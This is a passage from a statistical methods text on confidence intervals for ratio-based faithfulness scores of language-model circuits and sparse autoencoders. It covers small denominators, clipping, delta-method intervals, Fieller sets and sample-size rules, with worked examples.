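The score for this prompt also changed erratically as the circuit grew. Unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges but jumped to about 80 at a larger size, although a larger circuit would be expected to imitate the model better. Wu and colleagues explain that a small circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence, just as two different curves can cross at a point. Adding edges may bring the circuit closer to the model overall while moving it further away on that prompt. To reduce this noise, they also calculated a "pessimistic" score, the worst unfaithfulness at a given circuit size or any larger one they tested.

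They then calculated rank correlations, which measure whether one quantity tends to rise or fall as another rises. The correlation with the size of x was negative for pessimistic unfaithfulness and positive for the undivided gap, |x − y|, which confirmed the pattern described earlier.

The positive correlation is the stronger evidence. Dividing any gap by x tends to produce a negative correlation with x, even if the gap is unrelated to x. But if circuits were breaking down on small-effect prompts, the undivided gap should be larger on those prompts, and it tends to be smaller.

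Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis on IOI and on a task about predicting a later year, with both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The trends mostly held, although many individual correlations were not statistically significant. On the year task, however, the undivided gap first rose with x and then fell, so they left out prompts in the top 30% of each template's range of x. Leaving them out is reasonable for a claim about small effects, but the positive correlation therefore doesn't describe the whole dataset.

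A proposed mechanism called selective contribution scaling may explain why small-effect prompts score worse. Each edge's contribution to the full model's effect, x, is calculated so that the contributions add up to x. When x is larger, the most important edges contribute much more, while the many minor edges contribute about as much as before. A circuit made of the most important edges therefore accounts for a larger share of x when x is large.

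A simplified example with two prompts shows how this affects the ratio:

| | Large effect | Small effect |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of edges in the circuit (y) | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| Contribution of all other edges | 0.30 | −0.25 |
| Full-model effect (x) | 3.30 | 0.05 |
| Undivided gap | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Ratio | 91% | 600% |

The omitted edges have a slightly smaller absolute effect on the second prompt. But they nearly cancel the circuit's contribution there, so the full model's effect is tiny and the ratio is very large.

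### Is variation between prompts a defect?

Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should score similarly on all prompts for its task. They find the variation in the IOI scores concerning and recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. Wu and colleagues call this variation "largely benign" because they attribute it mostly to the division.

Wu and colleagues are right about the extreme scores, but small denominators can't explain the variation among ordinary prompts. The span of up to 50 percentage points that Miller and colleagues found covers only the middle half of the IOI scores, so extreme outliers don't widen it. In the normal approximation used above, only about 4% of prompts have an x below 1, and the middle half lie between 2.6 and 4.5. If the circuit fell short by the same 0.46 logits on every prompt, the middle half of the scores would run from 82% to 90%,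 a span of 8 points. At a typical x, a span of 50 points corresponds to a difference of about 1.8 logits in the circuit's output, a real difference in how well the circuit works.

Scores that involve no division can also vary widely. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that completes Python documentation in a four-layer model. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the probability of the correct answer varied a great deal between prompts. This doesn't show how much of the variation is due to the circuit, since the full model may also be more confident on some prompts than on others.

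Wu and colleagues provide better evidence: they tested a circuit fitted to one subject–verb prompt on a prompt from another template. On the second prompt, the full model's probability for the correct verb form exceeded that for the wrong form by 0.12. The circuit fitted to that prompt reduced this margin to 0.07, but the circuit fitted to the first prompt changed it to −0.22, making the wrong form more probable. This is a single example, chosen to show that circuits may not transfer, but it is a failure whatever denominator the metric uses. The tests with a separate circuit for each prompt could not reveal this kind of failure, but it could affect the IOI circuit, which has to work on 15 templates.

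Low variation in the ratio requires the circuit's error to shrink in proportion to x, so even a small constant error would make the ratio vary widely when x is close to zero. Plotting the undivided gap against x for every prompt would be a better test of Miller and colleagues' concern. Similar gaps across prompts, with a few huge ratios near x = 0, would support the benign explanation, but large gaps on prompts with a strong full-model effect would not.

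### What the usual repairs estimate

Researchers often deal with small denominators by removing prompts or limiting their influence. Each method changes the quantity that the score estimates.

| Repair | Quantity estimated | Remaining effect of a small x |
|---|---|---|
| Drop prompts with x closer to zero than a cutoff c | Mean ratio on the remaining prompts | The ratio can still be as large as y/c |
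| Keep only prompts that the model answers correctly | Mean ratio on those prompts | The ratio can still be huge if x is just above zero |
| Clip each ratio to between 0 and 1 | Mean of the clipped ratios | A near-tie can count as complete failure or complete success |
| Report the median | Ratio on a typical prompt | The prompt can land on the wrong side of the median, but the size of its ratio doesn't matter |

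A cutoff works only if it is large enough. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) use a ratio to study whether models rely on the reasoning steps they write before answering. They corrupt one step, remove the steps after it, measure how far the model's preference for the correct answer falls, and divide that fall by the original preference. The preference is the logit of the correct answer minus that of its closest competitor, in units of the typical standard deviation of the model's logits.

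They exclude samples in which the original preference is within 10⁻⁶ of zero, and report that this removed a negligible share of the data. But an x of 0.05 is 50,000 times the cutoff, so a prompt like the fifth one in the earlier example would be kept. If x were at the cutoff, a fall of 0.5 would give a score of 50 million percent.

The cutoff may remove little more than exact ties. Ye and colleagues ran the models in bfloat16, a number format with about two to three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so two logits in that range are either equal or at least 0.125 apart, unless the software calculates them more precisely. If the typical standard deviation were 2.5, the smallest non-zero preference would be 0.125/2.5 = 0.05. Rounding alone could change a preference by that much, so a useful cutoff would have to be well above 0.05.

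Their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are consistent with a few small denominators. The score for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B was 96%, with a 95% confidence interval from 72% to 119%. On a set of logic puzzles, its score was 84%, with an interval from 82% to 86%. Real differences between the mathematics problems could also explain the wider interval, and plotting the ratios against their denominators would help distinguish the two explanations.

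Raising the cutoff makes the score more stable, but the score then depends on which cutoff is used. In the earlier example of the line y = 0.8x + 0.3, with IOI-like values of x and only positive denominators, the population mean of the ratios rises by about one percentage point each time the cutoff is lowered tenfold. Lowering it from 0.1 to 10⁻⁶ adds nearly five points, and the mean does not converge as the cutoff approaches zero. Researchers who use a cutoff should therefore report its value, the number of prompts it removed, and the score at one or two other cutoffs.

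Ye and colleagues also keep only samples that the model answers correctly. As in the study of arithmetic circuits, this filter still allows small positive denominators. It also restricts the claim to prompts the model gets right. That hardly matters for IOI, where GPT-2 small is right 99.3% of the time, but it matters more on a harder task, especially when comparing models. In Ye and colleagues' bracket-matching task, for example, Llama-3.1-8B was right 64% of the time and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B 47%. If each model is scored only on the prompts it gets right, the scores may differ partly because the prompts differ.

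Clipping limits the influence of any one prompt, but it hides how badly a circuit fails, so Seth and colleagues make it optional and report unclipped scores by default. For example, an IOI circuit they found in Llama-3.2-1B scored −0.35 when they replaced everything outside it with zeros. The full model's logit difference was 1.69, but the circuit's was −0.57, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name.

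The other circuit, for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, recovered 85% of the effect when they replaced the activations outside the circuit with those from a harmless request. When they used zeros instead, the score was −2.61, and the model leaned towards complying with harmful requests. Clipping would have turned both −0.35 and −2.61 into 0, the score of a circuit that does no better than the baseline.

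Clipping individual ratios can also give the best and worst possible scores to two prompts with nearly the same effects. If x is 0.05 and y is 0.6, the circuit's effect is 12 times the model's, but the clipped ratio is 1, the same as for a perfect match. If x is −0.05 and y is still 0.6, the clipped ratio is 0.

The median exists even when the mean doesn't, but it can stay high even if the circuit fails on a large minority of prompts. If a circuit recovers about 95% of the effect on 60% of prompts and 20% on the rest, the median is still about 95%. Reporting the quartiles or the full distribution alongside the median would reveal the failure.

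The meaning of a median also depends on what it is taken over. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a median recovery of 0.95, with a range from 0.53 to 1.25, across 32 experimental settings rather than individual prompts. Recovery was usually high across those settings, but these figures don't show how much the ratio varied from prompt to prompt within each one.

### When the denominator is too large

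A large denominator makes a ratio stable, but it can also make poor results look good. This happens with loss recovered, a score for evaluating sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features, which researchers hope are easier to interpret than the original activations. To test one, researchers replace the activations at some point in the model with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability.

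*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, defines loss recovered as

(H\* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H_orig is the model's normal loss, H\* is the loss with the reconstructed activations, and H₀ is the loss after zero ablation. The formula has the same structure as the baseline-subtracted faithfulness ratio, and it is equal to

1 − (H\* − H_orig) / (H₀ − H_orig)

The denominator is now the damage done by zero ablation. Researchers often apply this ablation to the residual stream, the channel that carries information from each layer to the next. Setting it to zero erases everything the earlier layers computed, so the loss can rise enormously, and almost any reconstruction raises it less.

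In an invented example, a model's normal loss is 3. Zero ablation raises it to 12, and a milder ablation raises it to 5.

| Loss with reconstruction | Increase over normal loss | Score with zero ablation | Score with milder ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.1 | 98.9% | 95% |
| 3.3 | 0.3 | 96.7% | 85% |

An increase of 0.3 in loss means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about a quarter. With zero ablation as the baseline, the autoencoder still scores almost 97%, only two points below one that increases the loss a third as much. With the milder baseline, the gap is ten points.

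*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that scores based on zero ablation are not comparable with scores based on mean ablation. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) still uses zero ablation to scale both loss recovered and a similar score based on KL divergence, which measures how much the model's whole set of output probabilities has changed.

High scores also leave little room to compare methods. *C²R* (2026), which tests a new way of training sparse autoencoders, reports full loss recovery at every sparsity level tested for all but one type of autoencoder. If the loss was no higher than normal, any baseline would have given the same result. But with a denominator of 9, as in the example above, an increase of 0.03 would give 99.7%, which is hard to distinguish from full recovery on a chart. Reporting the increase in loss would show which case applies.

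A damaging baseline also makes confidence intervals look narrower. Suppose the increase of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.05 and both baselines are known exactly. The standard error of the score is about 0.6 percentage points with zero ablation and 2.5 points with the milder ablation. Both scores come from the same measurement, whose standard error is one sixth of the estimated increase, even though the zero-ablation score looks four times as precise.

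## Intervals from the delta method

The delta method replaces a nonlinear formula with its tangent at the estimate, because the standard error of a linear formula is easy to calculate. For the ratio of means, this reduces the problem to calculating the standard error of an average.

### From a ratio to a residual

Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the full-model effect and the circuit effect over n prompts, and let R be the true ratio E[y]/E[x]. The error in the estimated ratio is

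ȳ/x̄ − R = (ȳ − R·x̄)/x̄

The numerator on the right-hand side is the average of d = y − R·x over prompts. This residual is the circuit's effect on a prompt minus the effect it would have if it recovered exactly the fraction R on that prompt. The interval follows in three steps.

1. Linearise the error by replacing x̄ on the bottom with the true average, E[x]. The error is now the average residual divided by a constant.
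2. Find the standard error of the average residual. For n independent prompts, it is SD(d)/√n, where SD is the standard deviation.
3. Replace the unknown quantities with estimates, using ȳ/x̄ for R and x̄ for E[x].

The result, with R now standing for the estimate, is

SE(R) = SD(d) / (√n · x̄)

and the 95% interval is R ± 1.96·SE(R). Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, derive the same interval for online experiments at Microsoft. Their calculation gives each observation a term equal to d/E[x].

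The four prompts used earlier to illustrate covariance have x̄ = 3.5, ȳ = 3.0 and R = 0.857.

| Prompt | x | y | R·x | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.714 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.571 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.429 | 0.171 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.286 | −0.086 |

The residuals sum to zero, as they always do when R is the estimated ratio. Their standard deviation is 0.156, so the standard error is 0.156/(2 × 3.5) = 0.022 and the interval is 0.81 to 0.90. Four prompts are far too few to justify the multiplier of 1.96, but the arithmetic is the same for any number of prompts.

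The delta method never divides by a single prompt's x, so a near-zero x has little effect on the interval. In the five-prompt example, the prompt with a ratio of 1,200% has a residual of only 0.55.

Textbooks usually write the standard error with two variances and a covariance. Expanding the variance of y − R·x gives

Var(d) = Var(y) − 2R·Cov(x, y) + R²·Var(x)

and therefore

SE(R)² = [Var(y) − 2R·Cov(x, y) + R²·Var(x)] / (n·x̄²)

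Zepeda-Tello, Schomaker and colleagues (2022), in *The Delta-Method and Influence Function in Medical Statistics*, derive this version from the ratio's slope with respect to each average and provide R code. Their X is the numerator and their Y the denominator, which matters when adapting the code. The residual version is harder to get wrong because it needs only one new column of data and one standard deviation.

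### A running example

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit on 100 prompts. The full-model effect has a standard deviation of 2.0, the circuit effect has a standard deviation of 2.2, and their correlation is 0.8. Their covariance is the correlation times both standard deviations, or 0.8 × 2.0 × 2.2 = 3.52. These figures stay the same throughout, while the averages change.

In the strong case, x̄ is 3.0 and ȳ is 2.6, so R is 0.867. The variance of the residuals is

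4.84 − 2 × 0.867 × 3.52 + 0.867² × 4.00 = 1.74

Their standard deviation is 1.32, which makes the standard error 1.32/(10 × 3.0) = 0.044. The 95% interval is 0.780 to 0.953.

### Two common mistakes

One mistake is to treat the denominator as a known constant, as when a researcher divides every circuit effect by the full model's average and then calculates an ordinary standard error from the results. Franz found several published psychology studies that did this. The other mistake is to treat the numerator and denominator as independent, which is tempting when a paper reports only the two averages and their standard errors.

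| Calculation in the strong case | Variance used | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired by prompt (correct) | 1.74 | 0.044 | 0.780 to 0.953 |
| Denominator treated as constant | 4.84 | 0.073 | 0.723 to 1.010 |
| Numerator and denominator treated as independent | 7.84 | 0.093 | 0.684 to 1.050 |

Both mistaken intervals include 1, so they are consistent with the circuit fully matching the model's average effect, whereas the correct interval excludes 1. A researcher who assumed independence would also need 4.5 times as many prompts to get an interval as narrow as the correct one.

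Pairing narrows the interval because errors in the two averages largely cancel, as they did in the four-prompt example. In the formula, variation in the denominator adds R²·Var(x), or 3.00, but the covariance term subtracts 6.10.

Treating the denominator as constant makes the interval too wide if the covariance is more than half of R·Var(x), and too narrow if it is less. With the standard deviations and averages of the strong case, the threshold is a correlation of about 0.39. At a correlation of 0.2, the correct interval would be 0.702 to 1.031, wider than the one that ignores variation in the denominator. Franz warns that ignoring this variation often makes the interval too narrow, and *Design-Based Inference under Deep Domain Stratification* (2026), which concerns percentages estimated from household surveys, warns that it hides the instability of small denominators.

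Readers therefore can't reconstruct the interval from the two averages and their standard errors. A paper needs to report the covariance or the standard deviation of the residuals, or release the effects for each prompt.

### When the average effect is small

The other two cases have the same spread and correlation but smaller averages. In both, R is 0.80 and the standard deviation of the residuals is 1.33, almost the same as in the strong case.

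| Case | x̄ | ȳ | R | 95% interval | Standard errors between x̄ and zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.867 | 0.780 to 0.953 | 15 |
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.28 to 1.32 | 2.5 |
| Very weak | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.80 | −0.07 to 1.67 | 1.5 |

As the average in the denominator shrinks, delta-method intervals widen because the method divides the same residual error by a smaller number. But they don't widen enough, because the method approximates the ratio with a straight line, which no longer follows the ratio's curve over the range where the true average could lie.

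For the reciprocal 1/x̄, the straight line is much less accurate in the weak case than in the strong case. In the strong case, the reciprocal is 0.333 at the estimate. If the true average is two standard errors lower, at 2.6, the straight line gives 0.378 and the correct value is 0.385. In the weak case, if the true average is two standard errors below the estimate, at 0.1, the straight line gives 3.6 and the correct value is 10.

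The weak interval also conflicts with a simpler test. The true ratio can be zero only if the true average circuit effect is zero. The estimated average is 0.40, with a standard error of 0.22, so its 95% interval, −0.03 to 0.83, includes zero. Yet the interval for the ratio starts at 0.28, which excludes zero. The conflict arises because the delta method applies the residual spread of 1.33 found at the estimated ratio to every possible ratio, including zero. For a ratio of zero, the residual is y itself, which has a spread of 2.2. Fieller's method, covered in the next section, recalculates the spread for each possible ratio. It gives −0.18 to 1.52 for the weak case and no finite interval for the very weak one.

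The delta method's approximation can fail without any sign in the output, because the formula returns a finite interval centred on the estimate whenever x̄ isn't exactly zero. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch make the same point about economic data in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019). In one of their simulations, where the denominator had a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1, coverage came close to 95% only above 300,000 observations.

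Researchers therefore have to check the denominator separately. Franz recommends the delta method only if the standard error of x̄ is less than a third of x̄, which puts x̄ at least three standard errors from zero. Derumigny and colleagues propose a minimum number of observations:

n = 2·Var(x) / (α·x̄²)

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05. By this rule, the strong case needs 18 prompts, the weak case 640 and the very weak case about 1,780. The rule is equivalent to requiring x̄ to be at least 6.3 standard errors from zero, so it is stricter than Franz's.

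With 100 prompts, the strong case passes both checks and the other two fail both. If an average is between 3 and 6.3 standard errors from zero, the delta-method interval may be unreliable, so comparing it with Fieller's is a sensible precaution. In the weak case, x̄ is significantly different from zero at the 5% level, so a significance test alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Correcting the ratio for bias doesn't solve the problem either. The bias in the weak case is about −0.013 by the formula given earlier, far smaller than the interval's half-width of 0.52. Deng and colleagues recommend a correction, but their published algorithm adds the estimated bias to the ratio instead of subtracting it. This mistake makes no practical difference when the averages are as large as in the strong case.

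### The interval on a log scale

The interval can also be calculated for the logarithm of R and then converted back. The standard error of log R is approximately SE(R)/R, so the limits are

R · exp(±1.96·SE(R)/R)

*Quantifying Treatment Effects* (2024) gives this form for comparing the risks in two separate groups of patients. For paired data, the standard error must include the covariance, as it does in *Comparison of the likelihood ratios of two diagnostic tests* (2024), where the same patients take both tests. SE(R) computed from the residuals already includes the covariance.

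In the strong case, the log-scale interval is 0.785 to 0.957, almost the same as before. It extends slightly further above the estimate than below it, which suits the lopsided errors of a ratio. Inverting the ratio inverts the limits, which isn't true of the ordinary interval.

The log scale is usable only if both averages are positive and well away from zero. A log-scale interval can never include zero or a negative number, however weak the evidence, so it doesn't fix the problem in the weak case. There it gives 0.42 to 1.53, with a lower limit even further from zero than the ordinary interval's, although the data are consistent with a ratio of zero.

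Some circuits score below zero, such as the IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B, which scored −0.35 under zero ablation. Nakagawa, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mastering an Accurate and Generalizable Simulation-Based Method to Obtain Bias-corrected Point Estimates* that negative averages have no logarithm. Leaving such circuits out of a comparison would make the results look better than they are for the whole set, a form of the bias that *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analyses* (2019) describes for studies with negative results. The ordinary interval is the better default for faithfulness scores because it works for failing circuits and differs little from the log version for successful ones.

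### How many prompts are enough

Rearranging the formula gives the number of prompts needed for a chosen half-width h:

n = (1.96·SD(d) / (h·x̄))²

For a half-width of 0.05 in the strong case, a researcher needs (1.96 × 1.32/(0.05 × 3.0))², or about 298 prompts. A half-width of 0.025 requires four times as many, about 1,190. With 200 prompts, the size of the test sets in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, the half-width would be 0.061.

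The number of prompts needed depends as much on the average effect as on the spread of the residuals. A half-width of 0.05 requires about 10,900 prompts in the weak case and about 30,200 in the very weak case. With the strong case's residual spread and an average effect of 3.56, which Wang and colleagues measured for GPT-2 small on IOI, about 210 prompts would be enough.

A pilot run can supply SD(d) and x̄. If the pilot is small and the behaviour weak, x̄ may be too high by chance, and the calculation will give too few prompts. Repeating the calculation with x̄ one or two standard errors lower shows how much the result depends on x̄. In the weak case, lowering x̄ by one standard error, from 0.5 to 0.3, nearly triples the required number of prompts even if the residual spread stays the same.

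### Comparing two circuits on the same prompts

Researchers often want to know whether one circuit is more faithful than another. If they score circuits A and B on the same prompts, both ratios have the same denominator, so the difference is also a ratio of means:

R_A − R_B = (ȳ_A − ȳ_B)/x̄

The delta method applies as before. The residual for the difference is the difference between the two circuits' residuals, so

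SE(R_A − R_B) = SD(d_A − d_B) / (√n · x̄)

Suppose A is the circuit in the strong case. Circuit B has an average effect of 2.4 on the same prompts, so its ratio is 0.80. Its effect has the same standard deviation and correlation with x as A's. The two circuits' residuals have a correlation of 0.9, as might happen if the circuits share most of their components.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
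|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 0.867 | 0.780 to 0.953 |
| Circuit B | 0.800 | 0.713 to 0.887 |
| Difference, paired by prompt | 0.067 | 0.028 to 0.105 |
| Difference, circuits treated as independent | 0.067 | −0.056 to 0.189 |

The separate intervals overlap for most of their length, but the paired interval for the difference excludes zero. Overlapping intervals therefore don't show that two circuits are equally faithful. Most of the uncertainty in each score comes from prompts that affect both circuits alike, and this part cancels in the difference.

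The paired formula applies only when both scores come from the same prompts. If they come from two independent sets, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B found on prompts that ask about the first object in a list. The circuit scored 0.93 on such prompts and 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth object. If each set had 200 prompts and the same residual spread and average as the strong case, the half-width for this comparison would be about 0.09, far less than the drop of 0.66.

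Under the study's threshold, which allows for resampling variation, both circuits transferred to each other's variant of a task in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The threshold is based on one circuit's score at a time, so it does not account for similar errors canceling when the two scores are subtracted. A paired interval does, so it could detect smaller shortfalls when the two circuits make similar errors.

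Small differences between circuits need this kind of check even when the score is not a ratio. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. They compared circuits of equal size on 14 tasks, looking for cases where the circuit with the better score on 100 prompts reproduced fewer of the model's answers on another 100.

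Using resample ablation, they compared the published IOI circuit with altered versions of it and found such a reversal in 4.4% of pairs. They ran each prompt with three different sets of replacement activations, so the average loss of 0.33 percentage points is one answer out of 300, which could easily be chance.

Other reversals were much larger. Geng and colleagues compared altered circuits with one another on four language-model tasks and found 333 reversals of at least five percentage points under the same type of ablation. An interval for the difference can therefore show that circuit A has the higher score, but circuit A may still reproduce fewer of the model's answers.

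### The standard error of a mean of ratios

The mean of ratios doesn't need the delta method. Miller and colleagues, for example, computed the percentage recovered separately for each IOI prompt. The mean of n such ratios r is an ordinary average, so its standard error is SD(r)/√n.

This formula is valid for E[y/x] if the prompts are independent, the ratios have finite variance, and there are enough prompts for the average to be roughly normal. The variance is certain to be finite if x can't come close to zero or the researcher clips the ratios.

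*Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis* (2011) deals with a favourable case, the measurement of isotope ratios by counting ions, and finds that the mean of ratios and the ratio of means have approximately equal variances when the counts are large. It also shows that if every two ratios have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. A correlation of only 0.05 among the ratios from 100 prompts, perhaps because the prompts share a template, would therefore make the true standard error 2.4 times the one calculated by assuming independence.

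Even the strong case fails the second condition if x is normally distributed. The confidence interval for the ratio of means has a half-width of 0.09 on these data, but the mean of ratios has no finite variance.

The symptoms depend on whether the sample includes an extreme ratio. The five-prompt example includes one, and its mean of 310% has an interval from −126% to 746%. If one ratio M is far larger than all the others combined, the mean and its standard error are both about M/n for any number of prompts n. So when the standard error is about as large as the mean, one prompt may dominate the score.

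A sample without an extreme ratio is more misleading, because its interval can look narrow and reasonable. By the earlier calculation for the IOI data, more than nine in ten samples would have no extreme ratio. To decide whether the ordinary standard error applies, it is safer to check the smallest absolute values of x that the templates can produce, not only those in the sample.

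## Fieller's method, and when no finite interval is valid

The statistician E. C. Fieller developed Fieller's method in papers published between 1932 and 1954. It uses the same inputs as the delta method but recalculates the spread of the residuals for each possible ratio. The result, called the Fieller set, is often an ordinary interval but can be infinite.

### Testing every candidate ratio

Let ρ be a candidate for the true ratio of means. If ρ is correct, E[y] equals ρ·E[x], so the true value of ȳ − ρx̄ is zero. This quantity involves no division. With enough prompts it is approximately normal, even when ȳ/x̄ is not, so an ordinary test can check whether it differs from zero:

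T(ρ) = (ȳ − ρx̄) / √(s_y² − 2ρ·s_xy + ρ²·s_x²)

Here s_x² and s_y² are the squared standard errors of the two averages, and s_xy is their covariance. Each equals the corresponding variance or covariance across single prompts, divided by n. The Fieller set contains every ρ for which T(ρ) lies between −q and q, where q is 1.96 for a 95% level. In small samples, q should come from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Coverage is then exactly 95% if x and y are jointly normal.

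In the weak case of the running example, x̄ is 0.5, ȳ is 0.40, s_x² is 0.04, s_y² is 0.0484 and s_xy is 0.0352. Five candidates give these results:

| Candidate ρ | ȳ − ρx̄ | Standard error | T(ρ) | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.55 | 0.270 | 2.03 | No |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.220 | 1.82 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.133 | 0 | Yes |
| 1.5 | −0.35 | 0.181 | −1.93 | Yes |
| 1.6 | −0.40 | 0.195 | −2.05 | No |

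The delta method in effect uses 0.133 in every row, which is why its interval wrongly leaves out both 0 and 1.5.

There is no need to test candidates one by one. Squaring both sides of the condition and collecting the powers of ρ gives a quadratic inequality:

aρ² − 2bρ + c ≤ 0

with a = x̄² − q²s_x², b = x̄ȳ − q²s_xy and c = ȳ² − q²s_y². The limits are the values of ρ at which the left-hand side equals zero:

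ρ = (b ± √(b² − ac)) / a

In the weak case, a is 0.0963, b is 0.0648 and c is −0.0259, so the limits are −0.18 and 1.52.

### An interval, a gap or the whole line

The set is a finite interval when a is positive, and only then, because the quadratic opens upwards and is below zero only between the two limits. The coefficient a is positive exactly when x̄ is more than q standard errors from zero, which means the average full-model effect differs significantly from zero.

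If a is negative, the parabola opens downwards and is below zero outside the limits, so the set contains every number except those between them. If this parabola never reaches zero, the set is the whole number line. Ratsimalahelo (2025) notes in *Re-examining confidence intervals for ratios of parameters* that the set extends to infinity on only one side if a is exactly zero, which almost never happens with real measurements.

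The table adds a fourth case to the running example, with the same spread and correlation but a larger circuit effect.

| Case | x̄ | ȳ | Estimated ratio | Delta method | Fieller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.867 | 0.780 to 0.953 | 0.779 to 0.953 |
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.28 to 1.32 | −0.18 to 1.52 |
| Very weak | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.80 | −0.07 to 1.67 | Every number |
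| Very weak model, larger circuit effect | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.33 | 0.01 to 6.65 | Below −7.0 or above 1.8 |

In the last case, the circuit's average effect is clearly positive, but the full model's could be slightly above or below zero. The data are therefore consistent with very large positive or negative ratios but rule out ratios near zero. In the very weak case, the two averages could both be zero, so the data don't rule out any ratio.

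### The geometric picture

von Luxburg and Franz (2007) derive the same sets from a drawing in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*. Put the full model's average on the horizontal axis and the circuit's on the vertical axis. The sample is then a single point, (x̄, ȳ), and the slope of the line from the origin to that point is the estimated ratio.

Fieller's method can be drawn using an ellipse around the point. The ellipse is as wide as the 95% confidence interval for E[x] and as tall as the 95% interval for E[y], and the covariance determines its tilt. Fieller's limits are the slopes of the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse. The confidence set consists of the slopes of all the lines from the origin in the wedge between them.

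The ellipse extends horizontally from 2.6 to 3.4 in the strong case and from 0.11 to 0.89 in the weak case. Neither ellipse touches the vertical axis, so every line in the wedge has a finite slope. In the weak case, the wedge is wide because the ellipse is close to the axis.

With an x̄ of 0.3, the ellipse extends horizontally from −0.09 to 0.69 and crosses the vertical axis. If it doesn't contain the origin, the wedge includes the vertical line. As a line in the wedge rotates towards the vertical, its slope rises without limit, and just past the vertical its slope is large and negative. The confidence set is therefore two separate pieces on the number line, although the wedge is in one piece. If the ellipse contains the origin, every line through the origin passes through it, and no ratio can be excluded.

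The Fieller set has 95% coverage even though the ellipse contains the true pair of averages in only about 85% of samples. A ratio belongs to the set if its line through the origin meets the ellipse, so errors along the true ratio's line don't affect whether the set contains the true ratio. Projecting along that line reduces the line to a point and the ellipse to a 95% confidence interval for one ordinary average, which covers the point in 95% of samples. An ellipse large enough to contain the true pair 95% of the time would give sets that are wider than necessary.

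Readers who have only the two averages and their standard errors can replace the ellipse with a rectangle. They can calculate a 97.5% interval for each average and take the smallest and largest ratios that the two intervals allow. Von Luxburg and Franz prove that the resulting interval has at least 95% coverage whatever the correlation, provided that the two intervals are valid. However, it is wider. In the strong case, it is 0.61 to 1.21 instead of 0.78 to 0.95. With two 95% intervals, which are more common in papers, the guaranteed coverage falls to 90%.

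### How far the two methods can differ

Whether the delta method is close to Fieller's depends mainly on one number, which Ratsimalahelo calls h:

h = q²s_x² / x̄²

The set is finite when h is below 1, and the two methods converge as h approaches zero. In the running example, h is 0.02 in the strong case, 0.61 in the weak case and 1.7 in the very weak case.

The delta method's accuracy also depends on the sign of the score. Ratsimalahelo reports a finding by Hirschberg and Lye that the method does worst when the denominator is imprecise and the true ratio has the opposite sign to the correlation between numerator and denominator. A successful circuit usually avoids this combination because its ratio is positive and its effects are positively correlated with the model's. A circuit that favours the wrong answer may have a negative ratio while the correlation is still positive. If the circuit's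 average in the weak case were −0.40 instead of 0.40, the delta method would give −2.22 to 0.62, whereas the Fieller set would be −7.0 to 0.04. The delta interval would include 50%, which Fieller's test rejects, and leave out most of the large negative values that Fieller's test allows.

Franz found an even larger difference when reanalysing four ratios from a 2002 study by Pang, Gao and Wu. For one ratio, Fieller's upper limit was 498, while every other method's was below 10. The denominator was only just significantly different from zero, so slightly more noise would have made the confidence set unbounded. For another of the ratios, all the methods agreed. The limit of 498 therefore indicates a problem with the denominator and is not evidence that the ratio might plausibly be in the hundreds.

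Fieller's method requires only that the averages be approximately normal, even if the per-prompt values are not. In von Luxburg and Franz's simulations, it worked well with 20 observations even when one variable was highly skewed. When both variables had such heavy tails that their variances were infinite, its coverage was below 20% instead of the intended 90%. Per-prompt ratios can have tails like that, but Fieller's method averages the logit differences, which rarely contain such extreme values.

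### Why a method that always gives a finite interval must sometimes fail

No method can always return a finite interval with 95% coverage unless something other than the sample rules out denominators near zero. If the true denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero, any method that always returns a finite interval has coverage arbitrarily close to 0% for some true values, whatever its nominal level. Franz calls this the Gleser–Hwang theorem.

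Gleser and Hwang (1987) proved this for a family of regression problems in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*. Koschat (1987) proved in *A Characterization of the Fieller Solution* that no method that always gives a finite interval can guarantee a positive coverage level for the ratio of two normal means. Koschat also showed that, within a large class of sensible methods, only Fieller's has exactly the stated coverage.

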